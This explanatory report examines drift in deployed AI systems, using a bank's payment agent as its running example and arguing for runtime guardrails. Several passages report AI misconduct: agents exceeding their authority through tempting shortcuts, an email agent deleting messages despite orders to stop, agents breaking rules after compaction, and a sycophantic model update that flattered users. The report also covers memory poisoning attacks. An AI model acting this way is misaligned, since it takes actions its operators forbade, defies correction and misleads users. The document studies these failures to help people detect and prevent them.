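# Drift in deployed AI systems and the case for stronger runtime guardrails in healthcare, banking, telecom and other critical infrastructure

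## What a deployed AI system consists of and what drift means

Drift is a change over time in how a deployed AI system behaves on the same kind of task, or in how well its behaviour fits the task. An organisation usually tests a system, approves it based on the results, and then runs it for months or years. During that time, its owner edits the software, the supplier replaces the model, and the work changes. The original test results may therefore no longer apply to the current system or the work it now does.

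Retesting is one answer to this, and limits on the running system are another. A runtime guardrail is a mechanism outside the model that checks, limits or stops its outputs or actions while it is in use. A bank's guardrail might be a few lines of ordinary software that hold every transfer above £10,000 until a person approves it, regardless of the model's output.

The field has not yet agreed on how to measure drift, or even how to talk about it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), produced for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on the views of some 200 outside experts and a review of 87 papers. It lists detecting drift among the open barriers and the lack of performance baselines among the gaps. The missing baselines are arguably the more basic problem, because nobody can show that a system has changed without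 a record of what it did before.

### The parts that can change

An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. A bank's payment agent, for example, might read invoices and emails from business customers, check them against the bank's records and send the money.

The model here is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine how likely each output is for a given input. The weights change when the supplier issues a new version or the bank trains the model further on its own cases.

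The model retains nothing between calls. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes models as "stateless and stochastic", meaning that each call samples a new answer and only what the surrounding software puts back into the prompt carries over. The software must therefore give the payment agent everything it needs as text on every call. This text is the context. It holds the bank's standing instructions ("telephone the supplier before paying into a new account"), the current invoice and the results of earlier steps. It may also hold notes from memory, a store outside the model that persists between sessions. Tools are the functions the agent can call, such as a balance lookup, a search of the sanctions list or the transfer itself.

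The harness is the software that feeds the model text, runs its tools and manages its memory. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a paper that presents a test for agents, describes one harness's cycle. The harness loads the instructions and connects the tools. It assembles the context, calls the model, and checks whether the output is a final answer or a request for a tool. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. It then checks whether the accumulated text has passed a size limit. If it has, compaction replaces older text with a short summary. The payment agent might repeat this cycle a dozen times for a single awkward invoice.

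Where to draw the boundary of the harness is partly a matter of taste. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) excludes the weights, the training data and the environment the agent acts on. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) includes all code and configuration other than the model, even the settings that select which model to call and how randomly it samples. Under this wider definition, switching to another model is an edit to a configuration file, so a bank that logs changes to the model but not to settings could miss it. Under either definition, testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together, as Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says in its guidance on evaluations.

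The bank does not control the remaining parts. Incoming data changes as customers, currencies and invoice formats change. Users change their behavior too, for instance when staff learn which phrasing gets a payment through fastest. Some messages come from other agents, perhaps a supplier's invoicing agent, whose owner updates it without telling the bank.

A deployed system's behavior can change even when the model's weights do not. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for weeks that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three edits in the surrounding software. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it shipped a buggy change to how the harness cleared old reasoning from the context. On April 16, it added an instruction that capped the text between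 tool calls at 25 words. Each edit affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline, and at first the company could not distinguish the reports from ordinary complaints. It had reversed or fixed all three edits by April 20.

### A definition with three terms

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers had formally defined drift well before there were agents. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of that work, defines concept drift as a change in the joint probability of inputs and correct answers between two times. This probability equals P_t(x) × P_t(y|x), so the change can come from the inputs, from the relationship between inputs and answers, or from both.

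Both factors describe the world. Neither describes the system, because this literature mostly has in mind a fixed model that the world leaves behind. For an agent, whose own parts change, the definition needs another term. Let x be a task as it reaches the system from outside, y the correct action and a the action the system takes. Then:

- P_t(x) is how often each kind of task arrives at time t.
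- P_t(y|x) is the probability that a given action is the correct one for that task.
- B_t(a|x) is the probability that the system takes action a when it receives task x.

If cost(a, y) is the damage from doing a when y was correct, the average cost at time t is

L_t = Σ_x P_t(x) Σ_y P_t(y|x) Σ_a B_t(a|x) · cost(a, y)

and a change in any of the three terms can move it. A change in B_t is behavioural drift. A change in either of the P terms is data shift, and it produces drift once it alters how well the system's behaviour fits its work. The remedies have little in common.

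| What changes | In the payment agent | Kind of drift | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mix of tasks, P_t(x) | The bank wins exporters as customers and foreign invoices multiply | Data shift in the inputs, often "covariate" or "virtual" drift | Retest on the new mix; improve the agent on the cases now common; send unfamiliar ones to staff |
| The correct answers, P_t(y given x) | A new sanctions rule makes a formerly proper payment unlawful | Data shift in the answers, often "real" concept drift | Obtain the new rule or fresh labelled cases, then rewrite the instructions or retrain |
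| The system's behaviour, B_t(a given x) | After a software update the agent stops telephoning suppliers | Behavioural drift | Find the part that changed and restore it, or test and approve the new version |

The wrong remedy can do harm. Rolling back the software after a change in the law brings back an answer that is now illegal, and retraining the model does not fix a bug in the harness.

A change in the inputs alone can raise a system's error rate if the system makes more errors on some kinds of input than on others. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) proposes the name "pure covariate drift" for a change in the inputs that leaves the correct answer to each the same. If the payment agent gets 0.1% of domestic invoices wrong and 2% of foreign ones, and foreign invoices are 5% of the work, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or about 0.2%. If foreign invoices grow to 30%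 of the work, the rate rises to 0.67%, more than three times as high, even though the agent and the correct answers haven't changed. The older literature tends to treat this kind of drift as the milder case. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) concentrates on detectors of real drift, on the ground that real drift is what affects a predictor's performance.

### What drift is not

B_t is a probability distribution, so two runs of an unchanged agent can end differently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task of two benchmarks. They set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero where the supplier allowed it. Outcomes still varied, for reasons such as arithmetic rounding and server load. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run, and consistency had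 improved much less than accuracy over two years of new models.

This makes a quick before-and-after check unreliable. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, about 8% of five-attempt checks will show three or fewer successes, which would suggest a drop to 60% or lower even though nothing has changed.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes between runs. They took at least 30 samples for most questions and found that variance made up a larger share of the error as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Drift is a change in bias or variance between dates, so the presence of either on a single day is not drift. The finding implies that long jobs, the kind people most want to hand to agents, will vary most between two runs a month apart, even if the system has not changed.

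Some faults are present from the start but only show up later. Suppose the payment agent reads 03/04 on every invoice as 3 April, and in month seven the bank gets its first American supplier, who uses 03/04 to mean 4 March. B_t for that invoice has not changed since the day of approval. Comparing the agent's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour would therefore not reveal the fault, but broader testing at the start would have caught it.

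A deliberate attack can also be mistaken for drift. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document can corrupt an agent's memory and change its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session.

Some systems were never good enough, and researchers now use the word "drift" for this kind of incompetence too. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 648 tasks, each with a permitted route to the goal and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the agent's authority. The models best at finishing the tasks exceeded their authority in 43% to 61% of runs, although for 86% of the tasks analysed at least one run succeeded within bounds. These rates don't describe ordinary use, because every task deliberately included such a shortcut. The rates barely changed between repeated runs, with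 standard deviations below 0.02. This is a serious fault that was present from the first day, and a bank should find it before approving the system.

Other papers extend the term in different ways. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines drift within a single run, as the step from which the agent's actions no longer match any acceptable way of doing the task. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "baseline behavioural drift" for the random variation in responses to identical prompts. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports that detectable drift begins after a median of 73 interactions, but that figure comes from a simulation of 847 workflows and should not be used in a risk assessment as if it had been measured in deployed agents.

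### How an unchanged agent seems to go wrong over time

Suppose the payment agent has a 0.1% chance of a fault on each action, the same on every action and independent of what went before. The chance of getting through n actions cleanly is 0.999 multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of at least one fault = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault is 9.5% over 100 actions, 50% over 693 and 63% over 1,000. The risk is the same for every action, but a manager who watches one such agent will probably see two weeks without a fault and then a bad payment, and will be inclined to conclude that the agent has deteriorated. A manager at a bank that runs 10,000 of these actions a day will not get that impression, because about ten faults will appear on the first day.

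In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an AI agent has a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. This model fitted results from 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, about as well as the curve used by METR, the organisation that collected the results and measures AI abilities. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

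Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve with a shape parameter. A value of 1 means the failure rate is constant, a lower value means it falls during the task, and a higher value means it rises. The AI agents clustered around 0.6, and humans were at about 0.37. Taken at face value, these results mean that an agent's failure rate falls the further it gets into a task.

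*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the data cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task. The curve compares short tasks with long ones, and tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 1% chance of failure per action and the other half a constant 0.01%. Over the first few actions, the average failure rate is about 0.5%. By a thousand actions, practically every attempt at the hard tasks has failed, so only easy tasks remain and the average has dropped to about 0.01%, even though neither rate has changed. In Zhao's model, where difficulty multiplies the failure rate and does not depend on length, a fitted shape of 0.6 implies only that the true shape within a task is 0.6 or more, so the rate could be falling, constant or rising.

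Settling the matter requires a different experiment, one that gives an agent the same task at two lengths and compares its accuracy on the opening steps that both versions share. Zhao did this four times with two openly available models, and each time, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared opening steps. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists in the prompt, so the longer task was harder from the start, which is different from an agent becoming less accurate as it works.

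A laboratory experiment has also found a fault rate that rises during a run. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, one word per turn. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but their accuracy per turn then fell. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less prone to this. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even with a history full of wrong totals. Since such reasoning is now common, this mechanism may matter less for today's agents, but the experiment shows that a rising fault rate is possible.

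Restarting an agent reduces faults if its fault rate rises during a session, but not if the rate is constant. Suppose the payment agent's fault rate starts at 0.1% and climbs by 0.1 percentage points after every hundred actions in a session, reaching 1% in the tenth hundred. The chance of at least one fault in 1,000 actions is then 99.6%. If the bank restarts the agent after every hundred actions, the chance falls to 63%. If the rate is constant at 0.1%, the chance is 63% with or without restarts. The bank can tell the two cases apart by counting faults in each hundred actions, but not by recording the date of the first fault.

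Whether a rising rate counts as drift depends on how long a run lasts. If the agent starts afresh each morning and the rate rises in the same way each afternoon, then Friday's agent is the same as Monday's, and testing a full day's work before approval would have exposed the pattern. If the agent keeps one session open for six weeks, the rise is behavioural drift in the full sense.

### Three hard cases

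**The model is unchanged, but a rule has dropped out of its context.** In the morning, the payment agent's context included an instruction to telephone suppliers. By evening, compaction has summarised the conversation and left the instruction out, and the agent pays a new account without a call. Given identical text, the model would respond as it did on the day of approval. If x is defined as the text that reaches the model, then the input changed and the behaviour did not.

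That puts the boundary in the wrong place. The bank approved the whole system, so x has to be the invoice at the bank's door. Write H_t(c|x) for the probability that the harness and memory build context c for task x, and M(a|c) for the model's probability of action a given that context. Then

B_t(a|x) = Σ_c H_t(c|x) · M(a|c)

and B_t can change while M stands still. This is behavioural drift, with its cause and its cure in the harness. Claude Code's March bug was of this type. Once a session had sat idle for over an hour, the harness threw away the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, and the agent went on working with less and less of a record of why it had chosen its course. Users noticed forgetfulness and repetition. The bug had got past human and automated code review and several layers of tests, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

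**An updated model is better on average and worse at one task.** Say refunds are 5% of an agent's requests, and it handles 98% of them correctly, the same rate as for everything else. A new model handles 90% of refunds correctly and 99.5% of other requests. Overall accuracy rises to 99.0%, but the error rate on refunds rises fivefold. B_t has changed for every task, so all of this is behavioural drift, and whether it is welcome depends on the task. The definition therefore has to apply task by task. An average is also a poor measure to rely on for payments. When Rabanser and colleagues checked agents in a simulated customer-service job for broken rules, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models.

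**The system stays the same but the world changes.** A supplier is in good standing on Monday. On Tuesday the government sanctions it, but the agent still pays its invoice. B_t has not changed but P_t(y|x) has, so this is data shift, and it counts as drift because the agent's behaviour no longer fits the task. Comparing the agent's actions this week with last week's would show no change. If the agent checks suppliers against a live sanctions list, the list's contents are part of x, so Tuesday's invoice is a different input with a different right answer. The agent can then refuse the payment without any change to the agent itself. Much of the engineering against drift consists of turning facts that would otherwise go stale inside the system into inputs that it reads afresh.

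### What "unpredictable" can mean

People often call drift unpredictable, which can mean that its timing, size or direction is unknown. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) separates the size of a change from its timing, and does not count a change towards a known outcome as drift. That exclusion is too broad for deployed systems. A bank that schedules a new model for the first of the month knows the date but may know very little about how the model will affect refunds.

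The Claude Code edits illustrate all three. The company knew the direction of the lower reasoning setting's effect, because internal tests had shown slightly weaker results, but it misjudged how much users would mind. The memory bug was a problem of timing, since it had no effect in a session until the user had been away for an hour. The direction of the word limit's effect was unexpected. The limit looked like a matter of style, and weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation.

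What a guardrail can do depends on which of these is unknown. The £10,000 hold does not require a forecast of when the payment agent will start sending too much or how large the excess will be. It does not help if the agent drifts the other way and starts refusing payments it should make.

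## Drift caused by changing data and by model updates

The best-studied cause of drift is changing data, which can cause drift even when the model stays the same. Alongside its payment agent, a bank probably runs a much smaller model that scores each payment for the risk of fraud. To build it, the bank collects a year of past payments with known outcomes. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match those outcomes as closely as possible on average. The bank then freezes the numbers and deploys the model, so identical payments always get identical scores.

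### How a fixed model loses accuracy

A model can be accurate on average but inaccurate on some kinds of input. If its training year included 900,000 domestic payments and 300 to Vietnam, it scores payments to Vietnam mostly by extrapolating from the others. This has little effect on overall accuracy while such payments are rare, but accuracy falls as they become common, as it did with the payment agent's foreign invoices. Conversely, accuracy rises if business shifts towards the payments that the model scores most accurately.

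The relation between inputs and answers can change too. Suppose that in the training year, 30% of first payments to a new account at 3 a.m. were fraudulent. Then thousands of firms adopt accounting software that pays bills overnight, and the true share drops to 1%. The model still scores each of these payments as if the risk were 30%, so the bank blocks honest customers. More examples from the training year would not help, because they would reflect the old fraud rate. The inputs also shift in this example, because overnight payments become more common. The two kinds of shift often occur together.

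The model's own decisions can also change the data it later receives. Suppose the bank handles 10,000 payments a month. Of these, 1,000 are large first payments to new suppliers. 160 of those payments are fraudulent, as are 40 of the other 9,000.

1. In January, the model blocks all 1,000 large first payments. Staff release 50 after the customers prove them genuine, and nobody records whether the other 950 were frauds.
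2. At the end of the month, the bank retrains the model on January's completed payments, the only ones whose outcome it knows. These include 50 large first payments, all honest.
3. In February, the retrained model therefore scores large first payments as safe. All 1,000 go through, and the number of successful frauds rises from 40 to 200.
4. February's data contain the 160 extra frauds, so after the next retraining the model blocks large first payments again.

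The fraudsters behaved the same way every month. A real bank would train on a longer history, which would slow this cycle, but blocking a payment would still remove the evidence of whether it was fraudulent. One remedy is to investigate a random 100 of the 1,000 blocked payments and count each of those 100 ten times in training. About 16 of them will be frauds.

A model can change its own inputs without being retrained. If fraudsters notice that large payments fail, they will split them into small ones, and the fraud that reaches the model will no longer resemble the fraud in its training data. Rao and colleagues say that one challenge of monitoring is capturing feedback loops between people and AI.

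A loop of this kind can also form inside a vendor's training process for language models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company rewarded a playful "Nerdy" style during training without noticing that the reward favoured answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The habit then spread to answers outside that style. OpenAI attributes the spread to some of the model's outputs becoming training examples, which made the habit stronger. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI removed the reward after it found the cause, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit when it was released. Mentioning goblins in a metaphor is harmless, but a less visible habit could pass from version to version in the same way, and a customer would not escape it by upgrading.

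### Do 91% of models degrade?

People who sell or recommend monitoring often repeat that 91% of AI models degrade over time. The figure comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tested four standard kinds of model that predict a number (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network) on each of 32 datasets. Two datasets covered the weather in Basel, four covered waiting times at hospital outpatient facilities, 15 covered flight delays at US airports and 11 covered share prices. The researchers saw degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset.

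They simulated deployment thousands of times. Each time they picked a random start date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some number of days later. They then divided the later error by the error at the start:

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at the start

A relative error of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. In a separate analysis, the paper treats a model as still accurate if its relative error is below 2, but it gives no threshold for counting a pair among the 91%. That figure could therefore include pairs whose error barely rose, and it is not the share of models that became unfit for use.

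The pairs are also far from independent. Airports and shares account for 26 of the 32 datasets, and a storm or a market fall affects many of them at once. Some of the failures may come from a poor match between model and task. For example, a random forest predicts averages of values from its training data, so it cannot predict a share price higher than any it was trained on. If the share keeps rising, the model's error will grow.

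Vela and colleagues deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes and conclude that shifts in the data alone cannot explain the ageing they saw. They are right that the choice of model matters. On one dataset, the linear regression stayed accurate for years, while the neural network began to fail after a year of good results. But a frozen model of this type always gives the same output for the same input, so its expected error can rise only if the inputs, or their relation to the answers, have changed. The change may be too subtle to show in a plot, and some models are more sensitive to it than others.

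The study did not test language models, so it doesn't show how fast they age. That depends on what a model is used for. Reading the total off an invoice will be about as easy next year, but a model that answers questions about sanctions from its training data will be wrong as soon as the list changes. Forecasts that depend on recent knowledge seem to age steadily. *Dyport*, a benchmark for systems that predict biomedical discoveries, froze several of them at 2015 and tested them on each year from 2016 to 2022, and all of them got gradually worse.

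### Updates that the customer did not make

A bank that uses a vendor's language model sends text to the vendor's computers and receives text back through an interface called an API. Each request identifies the model by either an alias, which the vendor can point to a newer version at any time, or the name of a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made this problem widely known, though the models it tested are long out of date. It compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, asking each to reason step by step about whether 1,000 numbers were prime, half of which were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On another arithmetic task, GPT-4 fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. Random variation cannot explain changes of this size. Chen and colleagues found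 that an unchanged version gave inconsistent answers in only 2.8% and 7.0% of cases, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a measurement paper that surveys such work.

Critics replied that the study had measured changed behaviour rather than lost ability, and its data mostly support them. The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March. It labelled nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% on a test where half the numbers are prime. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%, against 51.0% for June. Most of the gap between the versions therefore came from whether the model wrote out its working.

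The distinction matters to a customer mainly when choosing a repair. A bank whose software relied on the March behaviour would have got wrong answers in June whether or not the model could still produce the right ones. A new prompt may restore the right answers if the model still has the ability, but otherwise the bank needs another model.

Results also depend heavily on the task. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, some of them daily. Chen and colleagues describe most of the shifts it recorded as below 5%.

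More recent work shows that this continued after 2023. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one API name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a larger search for changes, in which researchers sent hourly requests to 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, for more than four months. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to its possible next words. At one provider, Fireworks, they detected nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, or about 2.2 a year for each endpoint. They conclude that undisclosed changes are widespread even among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so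 publishing the weights does not guarantee that a company hosting them will keep its service the same. The method detects very small changes, which most customers may never have noticed.

### Why vendors' own tests missed the problem

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this behaviour to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

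The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the user trial results.

That trial was a weak check on this fault because it measured whether users liked the answers, and training had already pushed the model towards answers that users like. A more flattering model would do well in both training and the trial. The people who doubted the update judged it by a different standard, which is probably why they noticed a problem.

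By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the effects to be subtle.

Faults can also enter through the serving layer, the software and hardware that run a model's weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such bugs from August and September 2025:

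- **Misrouted requests.** From August 5, Anthropic's system sent some short requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for very long texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread work across servers made it much worse, and at the peak two days later it affected 16%.
- **Corrupted output.** From August 25, a wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely words probable, so that Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. Anthropic reversed it on September 2.
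- **A compiler bug.** A compiler translates software into instructions for a chip. New code released in late August exposed a fault in one, which could make the system discard the most probable next word. An older workaround had been hiding the fault, and Anthropic had removed it in the belief that it had fixed the cause. It reversed the change for one model on September 4 and for another on September 12.

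Anthropic's usual tests did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between hardware platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company received complaints in early August but did not open an investigation until late in the month.

The average rate of misrouting understates the effect on some customers. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. The rate also varied by platform, peaking at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service. Two banks using the same model version in the same week could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether it had got worse.

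User complaints about an AI system are not always caused by a large fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, investigated after weeks of complaints. The team found no single major cause, but it did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse and that a bug that could switch the language mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also begun to connect more tools, and sessions were using compaction (summarizing earlier context to free up space) more often. Some of the apparent decline may therefore have come from Codex doing harder work.

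The closest case from 2026 is the decline of Claude Code that spring, when three changes to the software around the model made the agent worse. Anthropic found that its API was unaffected, so customers running Claude models in their own harnesses would have avoided all three changes. The company has since promised to test more widely, and roll out gradually, any change that might make the agent less capable.

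Customers may have little information about a fault while it is happening. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from October 27, listed three affected API services for the GPT-6.1 Sol model. It did not give a cause, estimate how many requests were affected or describe the errors.

### What pinning a version does

Pinning means requesting a dated snapshot instead of an alias, so the vendor can't move a customer to new weights by redirecting a name. Chen and colleagues compared two snapshots of GPT-4 that were both still available, so a customer pinned to the March 2023 version would not have seen the June behaviour.

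Pinning a model version does not prevent changes to the software that serves it. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has previously stressed that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Yet a faulty upgrade to the serving software degraded some Claude Opus 4.1 requests for 56.5 hours in August 2025.

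*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a similar problem in an experiment on moral questions, where a pinned model behaved differently in August than it had in June. One measure of bias had halved, while a closely related one had not changed. The model had also begun to refuse two veterinary questions. It had used extended reasoning on 59% of runs in June, but used it on every run in the later setup that was closest to June's.

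*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 to evaluate agents that adapt to feedback, and measured how strongly the evaluator shaped their preferences. The effect was large in all eight runs in May 2026 but exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent update by the vendor the only plausible explanation, but nobody has confirmed one. A fault in the experiment's own software might also produce zeros in every run, for instance if the software could no longer read the evaluator's scores.

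Pinning a model version also does not prevent data shift, and it preserves the model's faults along with its strengths. A bank that pins its model for two years goes without the vendor's improvements while its customers, its suppliers and the law continue to change.

A vendor may keep the pinned version available for some time after releasing a successor, but eventually retires it, and the customer has to move to a newer one. New versions now arrive quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Sol one week after the original, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026). A bank that began a month-long review when the original came out would have spent more than three weeks of it on a version that already had a successor.

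The newer version may well be better overall but worse at something important. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of several families of open-weight chat models on trustworthiness benchmarks. Across 40 such comparisons, scores moved by 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 expected from chance alone under the study's assumptions, and 47.5% of the moves were downward. The study did not test the commercial models that most banks would rent, but its results give little reason to assume that an upgrade is safe.

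Even small differences in format can stop the software around a model from working. In a limited manual trial of several Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and another wrapped its answer in data nobody had requested. The paper proposes that customers write down what their software requires of each output, then test every new version against these requirements separately for each category of risk. Customers may also have to revise their prompts. Anthropic added the 25-word limit to Claude Code because the new Opus 4.7 was wordy, but the limit turned out to reduce the quality of both that model and its predecessor.

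The safest time to run these tests is while both versions are available. The bank can run both on the same recorded invoices, compare the results separately for refunds, foreign payments and new suppliers, and keep the old version as a fallback. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic update in about a day because it still had the previous model. A customer that finds a fault after the retirement date cannot go back, so it has to repair its prompts, switch to another model or return the work to staff. A bank can avoid forced retirement by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it then has to maintain the serving layer and deal with the kind of routing and compiler faults that took Anthropic weeks to find.

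## How long-running agents lose their rules and goals

Suppose the bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers and nobody changes the weights, the serving layer or the harness. Its payment agent can still behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday, because the model acts on the text in its context, and that text changes as the agent works. Each invoice adds emails, tool results and the agent's own replies to the context. When the text gets too long, the harness summarises it. Notes the agent saved on Monday re-enter the context on Thursday.

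### Rules lost in compaction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Willison quotes her as saying, "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, the agent tried to delete her emails despite repeated commands to stop. Yue's account is the only evidence for the cause. It also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, since compaction of older text should not have removed such recent commands.

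Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured this kind of failure under controlled conditions. Each test is a single session in which an early message sets a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of harmless work follows, and the harness replaces the older text with a summary. The agent is then asked to do exactly what the rule forbids. The request includes everything the agent needs to act, so the rule is its only reason to refuse. Ordinary software checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as an outside address in the recipient field.

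Chen tested seven models on nine tasks. Five tasks used company rules that no model could guess: no external email, no purchases above $100, emails in English only, database work in one region only, and no status reports by email. The other four used safety norms that models often follow without being told, such as not deleting a production database or disclosing a customer's social security number. Each model ran each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition.

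While the rule was visible, no model broke it in any of the 189 episodes. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30%. With no rule, they took the action it forbids in 47%, since most of these actions are ordinary and helpful. Rates after compaction varied widely by model: 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 41% for GPT-5.4-mini, 30% for Qwen3.6-27B, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. Chen points out that DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule (59% against 37%), but that is 16 of 27 episodes against 10 of 27, which could be chance. The overall rise is much less likely to be chance. In a larger run on five of the models, it was 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 43.

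The violations came from summaries that left the rule out. The agent broke the rule in 0% of the 90 episodes where a separate model judged that the summary had kept it, compared with 38% of the 315 where it judged that the rule had been lost. These counts include episodes with content from outside the organisation, which can also cause a summary to lose a rule. For 81 episodes with compaction alone, Chen used a majority vote of three judges and found nearly the same split, 0% of 18 against 40% of 63.

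Models that write careful summaries might also behave more carefully in general, so Chen tested the effect of the summaries by editing them directly. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when its summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also broke no rules when it worked from the full history of about 5,900 tokens (words or parts of words). For this model, then, the missing rule caused the violations, rather than the length of the history.

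Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five company rules and 15 runs for each pairing. The figures are the share of runs that broke the rule:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure and the agent does not. The summariser's role is well supported, because GLM looked immune in the main experiment but broke the rule in about half of its runs when it worked from another model's summaries. Chen goes too far in ruling out the agent, though. With DeepSeek writing the summaries, the rate of rule-breaking ran from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. A bank that switches to a cheaper model for summaries has therefore changed its agent, even if it keeps the model it tested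 for making payments. It may get no warning, because a pipeline can drop information while every component reports success (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026, *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*).

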